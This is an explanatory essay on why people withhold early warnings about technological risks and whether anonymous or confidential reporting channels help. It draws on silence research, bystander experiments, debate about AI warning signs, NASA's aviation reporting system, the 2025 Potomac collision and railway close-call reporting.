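# Anonymous reporting channels for early warnings about technological risks, and whether they overcome the reluctance to speak up

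## Why people who see a danger keep quiet

Anonymous reporting channels let people who work with a technology pass on a warning without giving their names. Aviation, railways, hospitals, spaceflight and large companies all have some version of them, often alongside channels that record the name but keep it secret. Companies that develop artificial intelligence (AI) have begun to set up their own. The case for anonymous channels assumes that somebody close to the work notices the problem first and says nothing because speaking is dangerous. Anonymity should help people who keep quiet out of fear, but it may not help those who have other reasons. An engineer who has talked herself out of a worry, or who expects nobody to read her report, gains little from anonymity.

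### Kinds of report and kinds of warning

An anonymous report is one whose author is unknown even to the person who receives it, such as an unsigned letter to a company's safety department. With a confidential report, the receiver knows the author but keeps the name from everyone else, as when American pilots write to the Aviation Safety Reporting System. With a protected report, a law or policy forbids punishing the author. For example, a nurse might write to a regulator under her own name in a country where her hospital may not dismiss her for it. Anonymous and confidential reports can also be protected.

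Anonymity, confidentiality and legal protection all have drawbacks. The recipient of an unsigned letter can't call the person who wrote it to ask which valve she meant. The recipient of a confidential report can, but the person reporting has to trust the recipient to keep her name secret. Legal protection doesn't conceal her identity, and it often takes effect only after her employer has dismissed her and the case has gone to a court or an agency.

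Some warnings describe an event, such as two aircraft that came too close, or a wrong dose that a nurse noticed before she gave it. Because an event has a time and place, an investigator can often check it against records without knowing who reported it. Other warnings state a judgement about a risk that has not yet shown itself, such as that a part will fail in cold weather, or that a company's tests would miss a dangerous ability in an AI model. There may be no record to check such a judgement against, so how seriously to take it depends a good deal on who makes it and what that person has seen, which anonymity hides. The person making the judgement can also doubt it more easily than someone reporting an event.

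### What employees give as their reasons

Milliken, Morrison and Hewlin (2003), in *An Exploratory Study of Employee Silence*, interviewed 40 full-time employees recruited from part-time management classes at a large urban university. The respondents worked in finance, consulting, pharmaceuticals, advertising and similar industries, and had spent an average of four years in their current jobs. The researchers asked them, in interviews of 25 to 45 minutes, whether they had ever felt unable to raise an issue with someone above them, what the issue was, and what they thought would have happened if they had raised it. Thirty-four of the 40 (85%) recalled at least one such occasion, on a matter they considered important. Only about half felt generally comfortable speaking up. The subject they most often felt unable to raise was the competence of a colleague or boss (37.5%), followed by faults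 in the way the organisation worked (35%). One man at a not-for-profit organisation said that his team generally did not tell project directors about "holes in the research process".

Most respondents gave several reasons for their silence. The counts below are converted from percentages. Twelve feared being labelled a "troublemaker" or "complainer", eleven feared damaging a working relationship, ten thought speaking up would change nothing, nine feared being punished by losing a job or promotion, and eight did not want to hurt or embarrass someone else. Thirteen mentioned their own inexperience or junior rank. Twelve pointed to a hierarchical or unwelcoming organisation, and eight to a distant or unsupportive supervisor.

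Fear of punishment is therefore real, though fewer people mentioned it than one would expect from the usual argument for anonymity. (With 40 respondents, the gap between nine and twelve means very little.) The fear of being labeled is more interesting, because a label is a punishment that no manager needs to order. Milliken and colleagues describe how this might happen, though they admit they are speculating. Coworkers hear that someone is a troublemaker and start to read her later questions in that light. They trust her less and leave her out of discussions. She then struggles to get the cooperation her job requires, and her work and prospects suffer. A law against retaliation for reporting would help her little, since nobody dismissed or demoted her. Hiding her name would help more, as long as the content of the report does not give her away, which it often will in a team of four.

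People who made the mistake themselves may also fear being punished for it. Anonymity can help with that, but so can immunity, a promise not to penalise people, within stated limits, for errors they report.

The ten respondents who saw no point in speaking are harder for an anonymous channel to persuade. Secrecy gives them no reason to expect a result, and may even discourage them further, because an organisation cannot easily tell an unknown author what it did with her report. NYU Stern's *Why Employees Often Don't Speak Up* describes a later laboratory experiment and two surveys, one of them among healthcare workers, in which Elizabeth Morrison, Kelly See and Caitlin Pan found that feeling powerless was an important source of silence. IEDP's *Why Don't Employees Speak-Up?* reports that the effect was considerably smaller when employees regarded their supervisor as open to input. Their silence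 depended on the reception they expected, which a channel can improve only if somebody visibly listens to the reports.

The interviews are limited because the respondents were fairly young, spoke from memory, and gave few examples involving physical danger. Milliken and colleagues suspect that any bias would lead respondents to under-report their silence, because management students like to think of themselves as people who speak up.

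### Rules that nobody wrote down

People can also stay silent without weighing the consequences at all. In *Implicit Voice Theories*, Detert and Edmondson (2011) studied the beliefs people take for granted about when and why speaking up at work is risky or inappropriate. In the first of four studies, based on interviews at a large corporation, these beliefs seemed to make employees reluctant to offer even suggestions that would have helped the company. A survey then examined how widely the beliefs were held elsewhere.

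*Implicit voice theories* (2012), a short summary on the blog From the pages, lists five beliefs about speaking up to a boss: that the boss probably identifies with whatever you want to criticise, that you need solid data or a solution before you speak, that you should not go over your boss's head, that you should not embarrass your boss, and that speaking up has bad consequences for you. According to the summary, these beliefs added significantly to the explanation of silence.

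Two of the five beliefs matter directly for early warnings. The belief that speaking up requires solid data rules out most judgements about a risk that has not yet shown itself, since by the time the data are solid the warning is no longer early. It also makes being wrong more embarrassing, because anyone who speaks without data has broken a rule as well as made a mistake. The belief that employees should not go over the boss's head discourages them from using almost any reporting channel, since such channels are usually meant to bypass the boss. If these beliefs work as automatically as Detert and Edmondson suggest, a promise of secrecy may not help, because employees keep quiet without weighing the risks of speaking. *Context, Implicit Theories, and Silence Motives*, a later paper that extends the idea to whole organisations, mentions a proposal that such beliefs begin in early socialisation,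 in which case a new reporting form would have to overcome long-held beliefs.

Some contracts explicitly restrict what employees can say. A non-disclosure agreement forbids an employee to pass on confidential information, and a non-disparagement clause forbids criticism of the company, sometimes long after the job has ended. Somebody with a large sum at stake has reason to comply even if she doubts that a court would enforce the clause. Anonymity makes the company less likely to trace a breach, but the employee is still breaking the contract, and that may deter the most scrupulous people. The obstacle remains unless the company releases its staff from the clause or the law overrides it for safety warnings.

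### What witnesses do to one another

Several people often see the same problem. About three quarters of the respondents who told Milliken and colleagues that they had kept quiet about an issue thought their co-workers were keeping quiet about it too. Two experiments by the psychologists John Darley and Bibb Latané show how having more witnesses can fail to produce more warnings.

The first is diffusion of responsibility, in which each witness feels less obliged to act because others could. Perpetrator Studies Network's *Bystander Intervention in Emergencies* (2019) describes an experiment in which students sat in separate rooms and talked over an intercom about problems of college life, each believing that between one and four others were on the line. They then heard what sounded like a medical emergency. Macmillan's social psychology textbook reports that 85% of participants who thought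 nobody else could hear the victim went to help before the apparent seizure ended, compared with 31% of those who thought four others were listening. According to FORRT's *Bystander Effect*, personality and background made little difference to who helped, so the situation seems to have mattered more than character.

If five real witnesses each had a 31% chance of acting, independently of the others, the chance that at least one would act is 1 − 0.69⁵, or about 84%, nearly the same as for a single witness. An organisation that needs only one report might therefore lose little from diffusion of responsibility alone.

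Witnesses stop acting independently once they can see each other. In a 1968 experiment by Latané and Darley, described in CNM's psychology textbook, participants filled in questionnaires in a small room while smoke came in through a wall vent and gradually filled the room. Of the participants who sat alone, 75% reported the smoke. When the other two people present were actors who glanced at the smoke and went back to their questionnaires, 10% did. In a third version, all three were real participants, and someone reported the smoke in only three of the eight groups. If each of the three had behaved like a person alone, at least one would have reported it in about 98% of groups (1 − 0.25³). Eight groups is a small sample, but the gap is large, and in this experiment company made it less likely that anyone would report the smoke.

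The usual explanation is pluralistic ignorance, in which each person privately worries, sees the others looking calm, and concludes that the worry is misplaced, without realizing that the others are doing the same. This explanation contains two steps that a reporting channel would affect very differently. People may stay worried but hide it out of embarrassment, or they may see that the others look calm and stop worrying. If each desk in the smoky room had carried a button that sent an unsigned alert to the experimenters, embarrassed participants would have pressed it, but those who had decided that the smoke was steam would not have.

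The participants' later explanations favour the second step. Those who had not reported the smoke told Latané and Darley they had decided it was not a fire. Many took it for steam or air-conditioning vapour, and two believed it was a "truth gas" meant to make them answer honestly. Almost all claimed to have paid little attention to the others in the room, which the results contradict, so their explanations deserve some caution. The intercom experiment also hints at this. Nobody could watch those participants decide, but being unseen did not restore their willingness to act, and most still failed to help in time when they thought others were listening.

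### The argument about fire alarms

Eliezer Yudkowsky, who writes about the dangers of artificial general intelligence (AGI), applied the smoke experiment to warnings about AI in *There's No Fire Alarm for Artificial General Intelligence* (2017). AGI usually means AI that matches people across most kinds of thinking. He notes that smoke under a door is stronger evidence of fire than a ringing bell, yet people leave when they hear the bell and hesitate when they see the smoke. He infers that they hesitate because they are afraid of looking foolish, not because they doubt there is a fire. The bell creates common knowledge, meaning that everybody knows about the alarm and knows that everybody else knows, so nobody loses face by leaving.

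Yudkowsky expects many signs that AGI is approaching but no clear alarm, because observers can always explain an impressive result by saying the task was easier than it looked. Experts can't be relied on to see what is coming either. In 1901, two years before they flew, Wilbur Wright told his brother that powered flight was fifty years away. In 1939, Enrico Fermi said he was 90% confident that uranium could not sustain a chain reaction, and three years later he oversaw one. Yudkowsky also describes a conference panel on which most of the well-known researchers agreed that AGI was very far off. He asked them to name the least impressive feat that they were very confident nobody would achieve within two years. After a silence, two of them gave tentative answers. He took this to mean that the confident public forecasts had never been based on much of a model.

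He offers a private test for people who feel too uncertain to act. They imagine that everyone on Earth shares their estimate of the danger and agrees on the right response. If acting then feels much easier, their uncertainty was about other people.

The two historical cases are hand-picked, and they concern forecasts of a technology's arrival more than warnings of harm. But later events support the argument on one point. Yudkowsky predicted that sceptics would keep pointing out that no AI could write a computer science paper or hold a truly sensible conversation. AI systems now do both, and people still disagree about how near AGI is and how dangerous it would be.

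In *Beyond fire alarms*, Katja Grace (2021), a researcher at AI Impacts, accepts that people act less on risks when others are watching, but disputes much of the rest of Yudkowsky's argument, starting with his account of how fire alarms work. In a filmed rerun of the smoke experiment, an alarm was also ringing, yet participants surrounded by actors stayed in their seats. In another film, people who heard an alarm waited for instructions, then responded readily to a person in a vest. Two films and a collection of tweets about ignored alarms are thin evidence, but they somewhat weaken the theory that alarms work by creating common knowledge, because anyone who knows that people sometimes ignore alarms cannot be sure that the others now regard leaving as respectable.

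She is also unsure that shame about fear explains the original experiment. A group might stay put because three people judge better than one, and a lone person might be the one who overreacts. She notes that the intercom result is hard for the theory to explain, since no one could see how the participants responded. She also finds many acts that show no fear just as hard to do in company, such as correcting a professor's equation or being the first to dance, so the obstacle may be a general reluctance to stand out.

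The larger disagreement is over whether people need a single decisive moment. Grace thinks that concern normally builds by small steps. When there may be a fire, someone asks whether anyone else can smell something, a second person agrees, and a third gets up to look. Whoever leaves first risks their reputation if there is no fire, but makes it easier for the next person to leave. On her account, worry about the ozone layer and about recombinant DNA grew in roughly this way, from a few concerned people and without any alarm that convinced everybody at once. Concern can build faster when people have evidence beyond their own unease, or a reason to act other than fear. Rules can help too, particularly when people write them long before the emergency, since proposing a cautious rule for some future occasion does not make someone look frightened.

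Grace's account seems more useful for designing a reporting channel because it identifies partial remedies, whereas Yudkowsky's leaves only individual resolve. For example, a rule that requires staff to report every test result above some threshold lets a nervous engineer report without admitting that she is nervous. Grace's account also reveals a weakness in anonymity. Colleagues could see the AI staff who spoke openly in 2026, just as people in a room can see the first person to leave. They cannot see an anonymous reporter, and if the organisation keeps the report to itself, other worried employees do not learn that anyone wrote one. A channel can therefore protect each reporter without reducing pluralistic ignorance.

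### Matching remedies to causes

None of these researchers set up a reporting channel and counted the reports. Milliken and colleagues recommend a confidential route outside the hierarchy, such as an ombudsman, but did not try one. The remedies below are therefore inferred from the causes of silence and need to be checked against the record of existing channels in aviation, railways, hospitals, spaceflight and companies.

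| Cause of silence | Remedy that could address it | Where the remedy may fall short |
|---|---|---|
| Fear of punishment for exposing a problem | Anonymity or confidentiality, with legal protection if the name comes out | The content of a report can identify its author, and the law reaches dismissal more easily than exclusion by colleagues |
| Fear of punishment for one's own mistake | Immunity, within stated limits | Colleagues may still think less of the reporter |
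| Embarrassment at being wrong | Anonymity, or a rule that requires reports of weak signs | A judgement without a name carries less weight |
| Belief that nothing will be done | Feedback on what the organisation did with the report | Feedback is hard to deliver to an unknown author |
| Diffusion of responsibility | A named addressee, whose job is to receive warnings and to ask each witness directly | The addressee may lack the power to act |
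| Pluralistic ignorance | Making shared worry visible, for example by publishing survey results or counts of similar reports | People who have already stopped worrying have nothing to report |
| Contracts that forbid disclosure | Legal protection that overrides the contract, or a written release from the company | Employees may not know what the law or the release covers |

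## The Aviation Safety Reporting System

The Aviation Safety Reporting System (ASRS) has collected reports of mistakes and hazards from American pilots, air traffic controllers and other aviation workers since April 1976. The Federal Aviation Administration (FAA), which regulates US aviation, largely pays for it, but NASA, the space agency, receives the reports. The system had to overcome pilots' reluctance to describe their own errors to an authority that could punish them, and to spread warnings that might otherwise go no further than a pilot's own airline.

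### A warning that stayed inside one airline

On 1 December 1974, TWA Flight 514 was approaching Dulles Airport, near Washington, in cloud when it hit a mountaintop in Virginia, killing everyone on board. NASA's *50 Years of Turning Safety Reports Into Safer Skies* (2026) recounts that the crew misunderstood a clearance from air traffic control and descended to 1,800 feet before they reached the part of the approach where that minimum applied.

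Six weeks earlier, a United Airlines crew had made the same mistake at night in the same place, narrowly missing the mountain and realising their error only after landing. According to NASA's *ASRS: The Case for Confidential Incident Reporting Systems*, they told United's new internal reporting programme, and the airline sent a cautionary notice to all its pilots, but no arrangement existed for passing it to TWA or anyone else. The warning failed to reach the TWA crew even though neither fear nor embarrassment had stopped the United crew from reporting, and their company had taken them seriously.

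The FAA started its own national reporting programme on 30 April 1975. On an early report form, the FAA promised not to take disciplinary action over an incident covered by the programme if somebody reported it within five days. Pilots who reported their own mistakes had to trust the agency to keep this promise, since it could fine them or suspend their licences. According to *Acquisition and Use of Incident Data*, attempts at incident reporting in aviation since the early 1940s had been disappointing mainly because people hesitated to describe their own errors to an authority that could discipline them.

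The FAA came to the same conclusion about itself, and in August 1975 it signed an agreement for NASA to receive and analyse the reports. NASA had researchers who wanted the data on human error, and it had no power over anyone's licence. The FAA had launched its own version only three and a half months earlier. That left little time for it to succeed or fail, so the change rested on a judgement about whom pilots would trust. NASA also set up an advisory committee of aviation groups, whose members helped design the system and recommended it to their unions. NASA credits them with much of the system's acceptance.

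### What happens to a report

Suppose a controller clears a pilot to climb to 10,000 feet, but the pilot sets the autopilot wrongly and levels off at 10,400. She notices, descends, and lands without further trouble, but she does not know whether anyone saw the error on radar.

She fills in a form on the ASRS website or mails a paper one. The form has space for a narrative and an identification strip for her name and contact details. Controllers, flight attendants, mechanics and drone operators have their own versions. NASA's *ASRS Program Briefing*, which covers the years to 2023, and FAA's *Aviation Safety Reporting Program* (2021), the advisory circular that governs the system, describe what follows.

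NASA first checks whether the report concerns a crime or an accident. It sends reports of crimes to the Department of Justice and the FAA, and reports of accidents to the FAA and the National Transportation Safety Board (NTSB), the federal agency that investigates accidents. NASA leaves the reporter's name on both kinds of report, and it asks people not to submit them. The pilot's altitude error is neither a crime nor an accident, so the report moves to the next step.

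Two analysts read the report within five working days. The staff include experienced pilots, controllers and mechanics. They sort the report by type, match it with any others about the same event, and look for hazards that somebody should hear about immediately. They also choose which reports deserve detailed analysis and a place in the public database.

If they choose hers, an analyst may telephone her. She may have written only that she missed the level-off, so the analyst can ask which autopilot mode she had selected, what the display showed, and whether a radio call distracted her. Her answers might reveal that what looked like carelessness began with a confusing display. Researchers who study human error need to know why a pilot acted as she did, and people seldom explain that fully on a form.

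NASA then deletes anything that could identify the reporter or anyone else in the report. It date-stamps the identification strip and returns it to the reporter without keeping a copy. After a check by another analyst, the de-identified record enters the database, and staff destroy all paper and electronic copies of the original report.

ASRS is therefore confidential, not anonymous, although the FAA uses both words in its circular. Once NASA has returned the strip and destroyed the original, nobody there can connect the pilot to her report. In 2021 the FAA stated that nobody had breached the system's confidentiality under NASA's management. The drawback of destroying the original is that NASA can ask the pilot questions only for a short time, so if her report turns out to matter five years later, investigators will have no way to find her and learn more than it contains.

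If the analysts see a hazard that needs correcting, NASA sends an alert, without names, to an organisation that could correct it, but NASA cannot order anyone to act. Urgent matters go out as Alert Bulletins and lesser ones as For Your Information notices, and NASA discusses some of them in a monthly teleconference with the FAA and others. In one case from 2023, a representative of Los Angeles airport replied that it would repaint, enlarge and move a faded "X" so that pilots would not mistake a piece of pavement for a taxiway. In another, the FAA found that two of its charts showed different directions for the same holding pattern and promised a correction.

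NASA had issued more than 8,150 alerts by April 2026. In February of that year it received 8,846 reports and sent 36 alerts, or about one for every 250 reports. NASA publishes examples of successful alerts, but it does not say in its briefing what share of alerts led to a correction. In the published examples, one office was responsible for fixing the problem and could do so cheaply, so they show little about what happens when a fix would be expensive or would inconvenience several organisations.

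Most reports never lead to an alert, and the pilot's probably would not. If other pilots learn from her mistake, it will be through the database or *CALLBACK*, a monthly newsletter of excerpts that NASA has published since 1979. NASA says the newsletter is read more than 1.5 million times a year, and users have searched the online database over 420,000 times since 2006. Both address the gap that the TWA accident exposed, because a pilot at one airline can now read about a mistake at another.

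NASA also credits ASRS with contributing to larger changes, such as crew resource management, which trains crews to share information and question one another, and the 1981 "sterile cockpit" rule, which restricts distractions during critical parts of a flight. Both claims come from an anniversary newsletter, and such changes have many causes. NASA acknowledges in the same newsletter that nobody can know how many accidents the system has prevented.

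### What the immunity covers

In its circular, the FAA promises that it will not ask NASA for information that could identify anyone in a report, and that NASA will not provide it. A federal regulation also forbids the FAA from using an ASRS report, or anything derived from one, to punish a violation of the flying rules, unless the report concerns a crime or an accident.

The second promise matters when the FAA learns about the error in some other way, for example from radar. It may still investigate and find that the pilot broke a rule. But it will not fine her or suspend her certificate, the American term for a pilot's licence, if she meets four conditions:

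1. The violation was inadvertent and not deliberate.
2. It did not involve a crime, an accident, or an FAA action that reveals a lack of qualification or competence.
3. No earlier FAA enforcement action has found that she committed a violation in the five years before the event.
4. She can prove that she sent NASA a written report within ten days of the violation, or of the date when she became aware of it or should have.

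The stamped strip is her proof that she filed a report. NASA keeps no copy of it, so the FAA learns that she filed only if she chooses to show it. The wording about awareness also helps pilots who find out about an event late. Martin, who counsels members of a pilots' legal services plan, advises them to file even more than ten days after the event.

The protection falls short of full immunity. A finding of violation can still go on the pilot's record, and she would then be ineligible for the waiver for any further violation over the next five years. The waiver covers action by the FAA, not by her employer. The ban on using the reports is a regulation, but the waiver is FAA policy, set out in a document that by its own terms lacks the force of law. A separate programme covers controllers.

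The exclusion of deliberate violations matters most for warnings about risk. A pilot who knowingly flies with a defect because her company is short of aircraft has seen something worth reporting, but she would not qualify for the waiver, and only NASA's confidentiality would protect her. Someone who reports a faded runway marking has usually broken no rule and needs no waiver. The waiver removes one of the fears described earlier, that of being punished for one's own honest mistake, but it does not help a mechanic who worries about what her boss will think.

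### Who files, and what the numbers can show

In 2023, the latest full year in its briefing, NASA received 106,087 reports, or about 8,800 a month. Volume has risen since. ACSF's *ASAP Mid Year Safety Review* (2025), from a safety group for charter operators, gives an average of 11,000 a month for the first part of 2025, and NASA reported in April 2026 that it generally received more than 10,000 a month. The system received about 400 a month in its early days, and the total now exceeds 2.3 million reports.

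In February 2026, airline and air-taxi pilots wrote 53% of the reports, general aviation pilots (mainly private and recreational flyers) 16%, and flight attendants 15%. Controllers and mechanics each wrote about 3%. Controllers have their own programme, which may partly explain their low share.

These numbers are an unreliable measure of danger. Between 2019 and 2020, intake fell by 39%, from 107,879 reports to 65,656, which NASA (2021) attributed to the pandemic's effect on the number of flights. Even a count adjusted for the number of flights would reflect both how often events happen and how often people report them. A publicity campaign or a new online form can increase reporting even if events are no more frequent.

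The charter operators had the same difficulty with their own reports. Between January and June 2025, the monthly number fell from 210 to 146. ACSF suggested seasonal effects and better safety as possible reasons, but added that participation might have dropped. The count alone is not enough to tell whether the fall was good news or bad.

The reports also contain errors. In the introduction to its copy of the database, the FAA notes that even senior pilots often misjudge how far an aircraft has dropped in turbulence, as flight recorders later show. NASA warns in *ASRS Database Online* that it does not verify the reports. Since analysts select which reports to code in full, a search of the public database covers only part of what people sent. SKYbrary's *Aviation Safety Reporting System (ASRS)* cautions that people have commonly treated the data as a valid statistical sample when it is not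 one. However, an alert requires only evidence that a hazard exists, which a single credible report can provide.

Immunity may also cause the database to overrepresent rule violations relative to other hazards. A pilot who strays from her altitude has a legal reason to file, whereas one who notices a badly designed procedure but follows it correctly has none. It is uncertain how many reports are filed for self-protection. The FAA acknowledges that some people report to reduce their culpability, and claims that this is becoming the exception as confidence in the system grows, but it offers no figures.

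Some indirect evidence suggests that other motives matter. Of the 1,556 alerts that NASA classified by subject between 2014 and 2023, 389 concerned the condition of airport facilities and 295 concerned aircraft systems. Most of the people who reported these faults had not caused them. This evidence is limited, because some may have filed after a bad marking led them into a violation, and alerts come from a small minority of reports.

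A pilot's motive for filing may not matter much for learning about errors. Even if she files only to keep her licence, she still has to describe what happened, and the analyst can still ask her about the autopilot. Self-interest may shape her account, since the waiver requires the error to be inadvertent and she has good reason to describe it that way. But motive does matter in judging whether confidential channels overcome reluctance to speak up. Much of the reporting volume may reflect the waiver, which other industries cannot easily copy because most workers do not hold a federal licence that a regulator could suspend.

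Other industries have copied the model all the same. NASA runs a version for American railways, and hospitals have borrowed from it.

### Programmes run by the airlines

Many pilots now report first to their own airline through an Aviation Safety Action Program (ASAP). A committee with members from management, the union and the FAA reviews each report. It accepts a report only if the report is timely and detailed, any violation was inadvertent and did not involve gross negligence, and the event does not appear to involve crime, drugs, alcohol or deliberate falsehood. Nobody may use an accepted report as the basis for disciplinary action. Air traffic controllers have an equivalent, the Air Traffic Safety Action Program.

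ASAP has a practical advantage over ASRS because its committee includes people from the airline, who can change its training or procedures, whereas NASA can only write to others about a problem. An airline also gets reports about its own routes and aircraft, possibly more than a national system would receive.

The weakness of an airline's own reporting programme is that the company has an interest in what the reports contain. *ASRS: The Case for Confidential Incident Reporting Systems* lists the risks: fear of liability can distort an investigation, reporters may hold back about colleagues, and managers may suppress information that embarrasses the company or helps a competitor. Others also can't learn from a report that stays inside the company, as happened when United's warning never reached TWA. Most airline programmes support sharing their reports with ASRS, and a pilot can submit to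 both through one system.

Another programme, Aviation Safety Information Analysis and Sharing (ASIAS), pools reports and flight data from across the industry. By 2024 it had more than 250 participants, including 45 airlines. The MITRE Corporation, a contractor, removes identities from the data and sends members the combined results. On paper, the American system had several programmes that closed the gap of 1974.

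### The collision near Washington

On the evening of 29 January 2025, an Army Black Hawk helicopter and a regional jet flying for American Airlines collided over the Potomac River, about half a mile from Ronald Reagan Washington National Airport (DCA). All 67 people aboard the two aircraft died. Homendy (2026), chair of the National Transportation Safety Board (NTSB), reconstructed the last minutes in *On The NTSB Final Report on the DCA Midair Collision*.

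One controller was handling both the helicopters and the airliners. He asked the jet's crew to land on runway 33 instead of runway 1, which took them across a helicopter route along the river. He told the helicopter crew that the jet was circling to runway 33, but they did not hear the word "circling" because radio reception was poor. They replied that they had the traffic in sight and asked to keep clear of it by eye, an arrangement called visual separation. About twenty seconds before the collision, the controller told them to pass behind the jet, but a microphone switch pressed briefly in the helicopter blocked part of the instruction.

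The helicopter route left little vertical separation from landing jets. In the NTSB's final report, *Midair Collision over the Potomac River* (2026), investigators calculated that a helicopter at 200 feet over the river's eastern bank would pass about 75 feet below a jet on the normal glide path to runway 33. The gap would be smaller farther from the bank.

The investigators then looked for earlier warnings. They searched six reporting systems and found close calls near the airport in five.

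| System | Who reports | Close calls near the airport | Who could see the reports |
|---|---|---|---|
| Aviation Safety Action Program | Airline pilots, voluntarily | 85, February 2020 to October 2024 | The airline and ASIAS |
| Air Traffic Safety Action Program | Controllers, voluntarily | 26, January 2011 to August 2023 | The FAA's air traffic branch and ASIAS |
| Mandatory Occurrence Reports | Controllers, by rule | 90, March 2013 to March 2024 | The FAA's air traffic branch and ASIAS |
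| Near Midair Collision System | Pilots and controllers | 30, between aircraft of any kind, January 1987 to March 2021 | The public until 2021, and the FAA |
| ASRS | Anyone in aviation | 33, 1988 to 2024 | The public |
| Army near-miss reports | Army personnel, voluntarily | None, October 2019 to February 2025 | The Army |

Some of these reports may describe the same events, but the NTSB concluded that people had reported more than one close call a month, on average, in the four years before the accident. ASRS held surprisingly few of them. One likely reason is that the public database includes only some of the reports NASA receives.

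In April 2024, nine months before the collision, a pilot reported to ASRS that a helicopter had been about 300 feet below during an approach to the same airport. The controller had given no warning. The pilot asked for better separation between arriving aircraft and the helicopters that flew along the river. In other reports, pilots described near misses on the way to runway 33 and helicopters above their permitted height, and controllers described the strain of working the helicopter and airliner positions together. All of these conditions were present on the night of the accident.

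Radar recorded far more encounters. Between October 2021 and December 2024, an airliner and a helicopter came within one nautical mile horizontally and 400 feet vertically of each other 15,214 times. In 85 of those encounters, they were less than 1,500 feet apart horizontally and less than 200 feet apart vertically. This count is separate from the 85 pilot reports. The final report attributes the 15,214 figure to radar, so nobody had to speak up for those encounters to be on record. The figure is easy to mistake for a count of ignored warnings, and in March 2025 FlightGlobal quoted Homendy as saying that the data came from a voluntary reporting system.

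Most of the 15,214 encounters may not have been dangerous, since radar cannot show whether the crews had each other in sight. A narrower count may be fairer. From 2018 to early 2025, helicopters on the two routes by the airport came within 500 feet of arriving or departing aircraft 5.6 times a month, or about 67 times a year. Pilots filed about 18 ASAP reports of close calls a year. The voluntary reports seem to have captured only a fraction of the encounters, although the periods and definitions differ, and a pilot who can see the helicopter may find nothing to report.

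Each organisation saw part of this. PSA, the airline that operated the jet, reviewed its own pilots' reports and the pooled collision alerts but had no access to the radar measurements, and it found no heightened risk of a collision with helicopters. The pilots' and controllers' unions, which sat on the review committees, did not identify one either. Helicopter operators mostly did not know when they had triggered a collision alarm in an airliner's cockpit. One operator changed its procedures when it learned that it had done so. The Army had not joined ASIAS and did not ask the FAA for data.

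Confidentiality contributed to this fragmentation. The airlines' reports are proprietary, and outsiders can see only de-identified summaries. Even the NTSB, investigating 67 deaths, received only summaries of the ASAP reports, under an agreement that requires approval from the ASIAS board. The restrictions give pilots and airlines a reason to contribute but make it harder for outsiders to notice that several people are describing the same stretch of river.

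The FAA's air traffic branch could consult nearly all of these sources. One of its automated systems flagged 874 potentially risky encounters around the airport between June 2022 and May 2025, a few months after the accident. FAA reviewers classified none of them as a near midair collision. According to the NTSB, they focused on whether anyone had broken a regulation and did not normally look up the voluntary reports. They rarely combined the pilots' descriptions with the radar tracks, though both were available. There was also no agreed definition of "too close". Price (2026), in *Midair Collision Involving US Army PAT25 and PSA Airlines Flight 5342*, noted that early estimates of close encounters conflicted with later ones, and investigators had to form a separate group to resolve the discrepancies.

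The warning is easier to see in hindsight. The 85 ASAP reports of helicopter close calls were among 16,116 that mentioned the airport, about one in 190. Airliners' collision-avoidance equipment ordered pilots to climb or descend 13.9 times per 10,000 flights near Washington, against a national average of 21.7, so by this measure the airport looked safer than most. But the equipment does not issue those orders below 900 feet, and the dangerous crossing was lower than that, so the figure did not cover the place where the aircraft collided.

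People at the control tower had seen the danger without this analysis. After a near miss between a military helicopter and a regional jet in 2013, near the site of the later collision, they formed a working group on helicopter traffic. They proposed moving or eliminating the section of the route beside the airport, and in later years again recommended moving it. The FAA did not adopt the change, and members recalled hearing little from senior management about why. They also asked for warnings of collision "hotspots" on the helicopter chart. The FAA refused because its charting rules used that term for movement on the ground.

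This part of the case is the hardest to reconcile with the hope that better channels will fix the problem. The controllers gave their warning more than once, under their own names, and proposed a remedy, so confidentiality would have added nothing. Their proposals needed a decision from people who were also under pressure to keep traffic moving at a busy airport, which was a much larger request than repainting a marking. Meanwhile, the tower's staff had grown used to what they called making it work, by relying on visual separation and sending some arrivals to runway 33.

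Controllers at the tower told investigators that they felt comfortable using their reporting programme, and they had filed about 40 reports a year on all subjects. But some staff in the agency's wider air traffic branch feared retaliation, and a few were willing to speak to the NTSB only because they had retired or were about to. One safety specialist, who waited until her retirement was final, described harassment for resisting unsafe practices and several occasions when colleagues had failed to file required reports. At the investigative hearing, the NTSB separated managers from their subordinates because it was concerned that the managers' presence was influencing the answers.

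Army pilots reported even less. The battalion that regularly flew the Washington routes had no hazard reports on file about those routes, and its brigade's pilots had submitted none on any subject in the preceding year. Company safety officers did most of the safety paperwork, and no pilot described entering an event directly. The pilots gave no reason for not reporting. The NTSB pointed to research on other pilots, who cited the effort of filing, fear of the consequences, and doubt that reporting would change anything. It recommended that the Army survey its helicopter pilots to find out which of these reasons applied. It also asked the FAA to define close encounters objectively, publish a database of them, and tell operators promptly when their aircraft had been involved in one.

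## Close-call reporting on American railways

The Confidential Close Call Reporting System (C3RS) lets American railway workers report mistakes and hazards to NASA and protects them from punishment for some of the errors they describe. The Federal Railroad Administration (FRA), which regulates railway safety, borrowed the design from aviation and began testing it in 2007. The FRA also paid for an evaluation that compared accident records before and after each trial began, a rare attempt to find out whether such a system prevents accidents.

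Railway workers had particular reasons for keeping quiet. *Confidential Close Call Reporting System (C3RS) Lessons Learned Evaluation* (Ranney, Davey and colleagues, 2019) describes an industry that relied on command and discipline, where the Federal Employers' Liability Act of 1908 added to the distrust. Under the Act, injured railway workers can get compensation only by proving that the railway was negligent, and they receive less if they were partly to blame. Each side therefore gains by blaming the other, and a worker who explains candidly how an accident happened may lose money. Unions, railways and the Federal Railroad Administration (FRA) took two years to negotiate a model agreement, and the FRA did not finish recruiting four railways to try it until 2010.

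### From a damaged switch to a repair

A switch is the movable section of rail that steers trains from one track to another. If a crew in a rail yard drives a train through a switch set for the wrong track, they can damage it badly enough to derail the next train. Workers at one trial site told the evaluators that crews used to try to repair such switches themselves to avoid discipline, and sometimes got it wrong.

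Under C3RS, the crew promptly tells a supervisor, so that a qualified mechanic can repair the switch, and also sends a report to NASA. NASA handles the report much as it handles a pilot's. The Bureau of Transportation Statistics, another federal agency, handled reports from the first three trial sites. According to the Federal Railroad Administration's *Reporting a Close Call*, a de-identified summary then goes to the railway's peer review team if the worker has ticked a box allowing it.

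The team consists of union representatives, managers and an FRA inspector. They look for causes by repeatedly asking why something happened. They may find, for example, that the crew was tired or could not see in the dark which way the switch was set. The team recommends a remedy, and higher-level managers decide whether to adopt anything the team cannot arrange itself. At one site the railway improved the lighting and painted the switches. Three sites redesigned the hard-to-read bulletins that tell crews about temporary speed limits.

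This arrangement combines two features that American aviation mostly keeps separate. An outside agency receives the reports, as in the Aviation Safety Reporting System, and people who know the yard discuss them and can get changes made, as in the airlines' own programmes.

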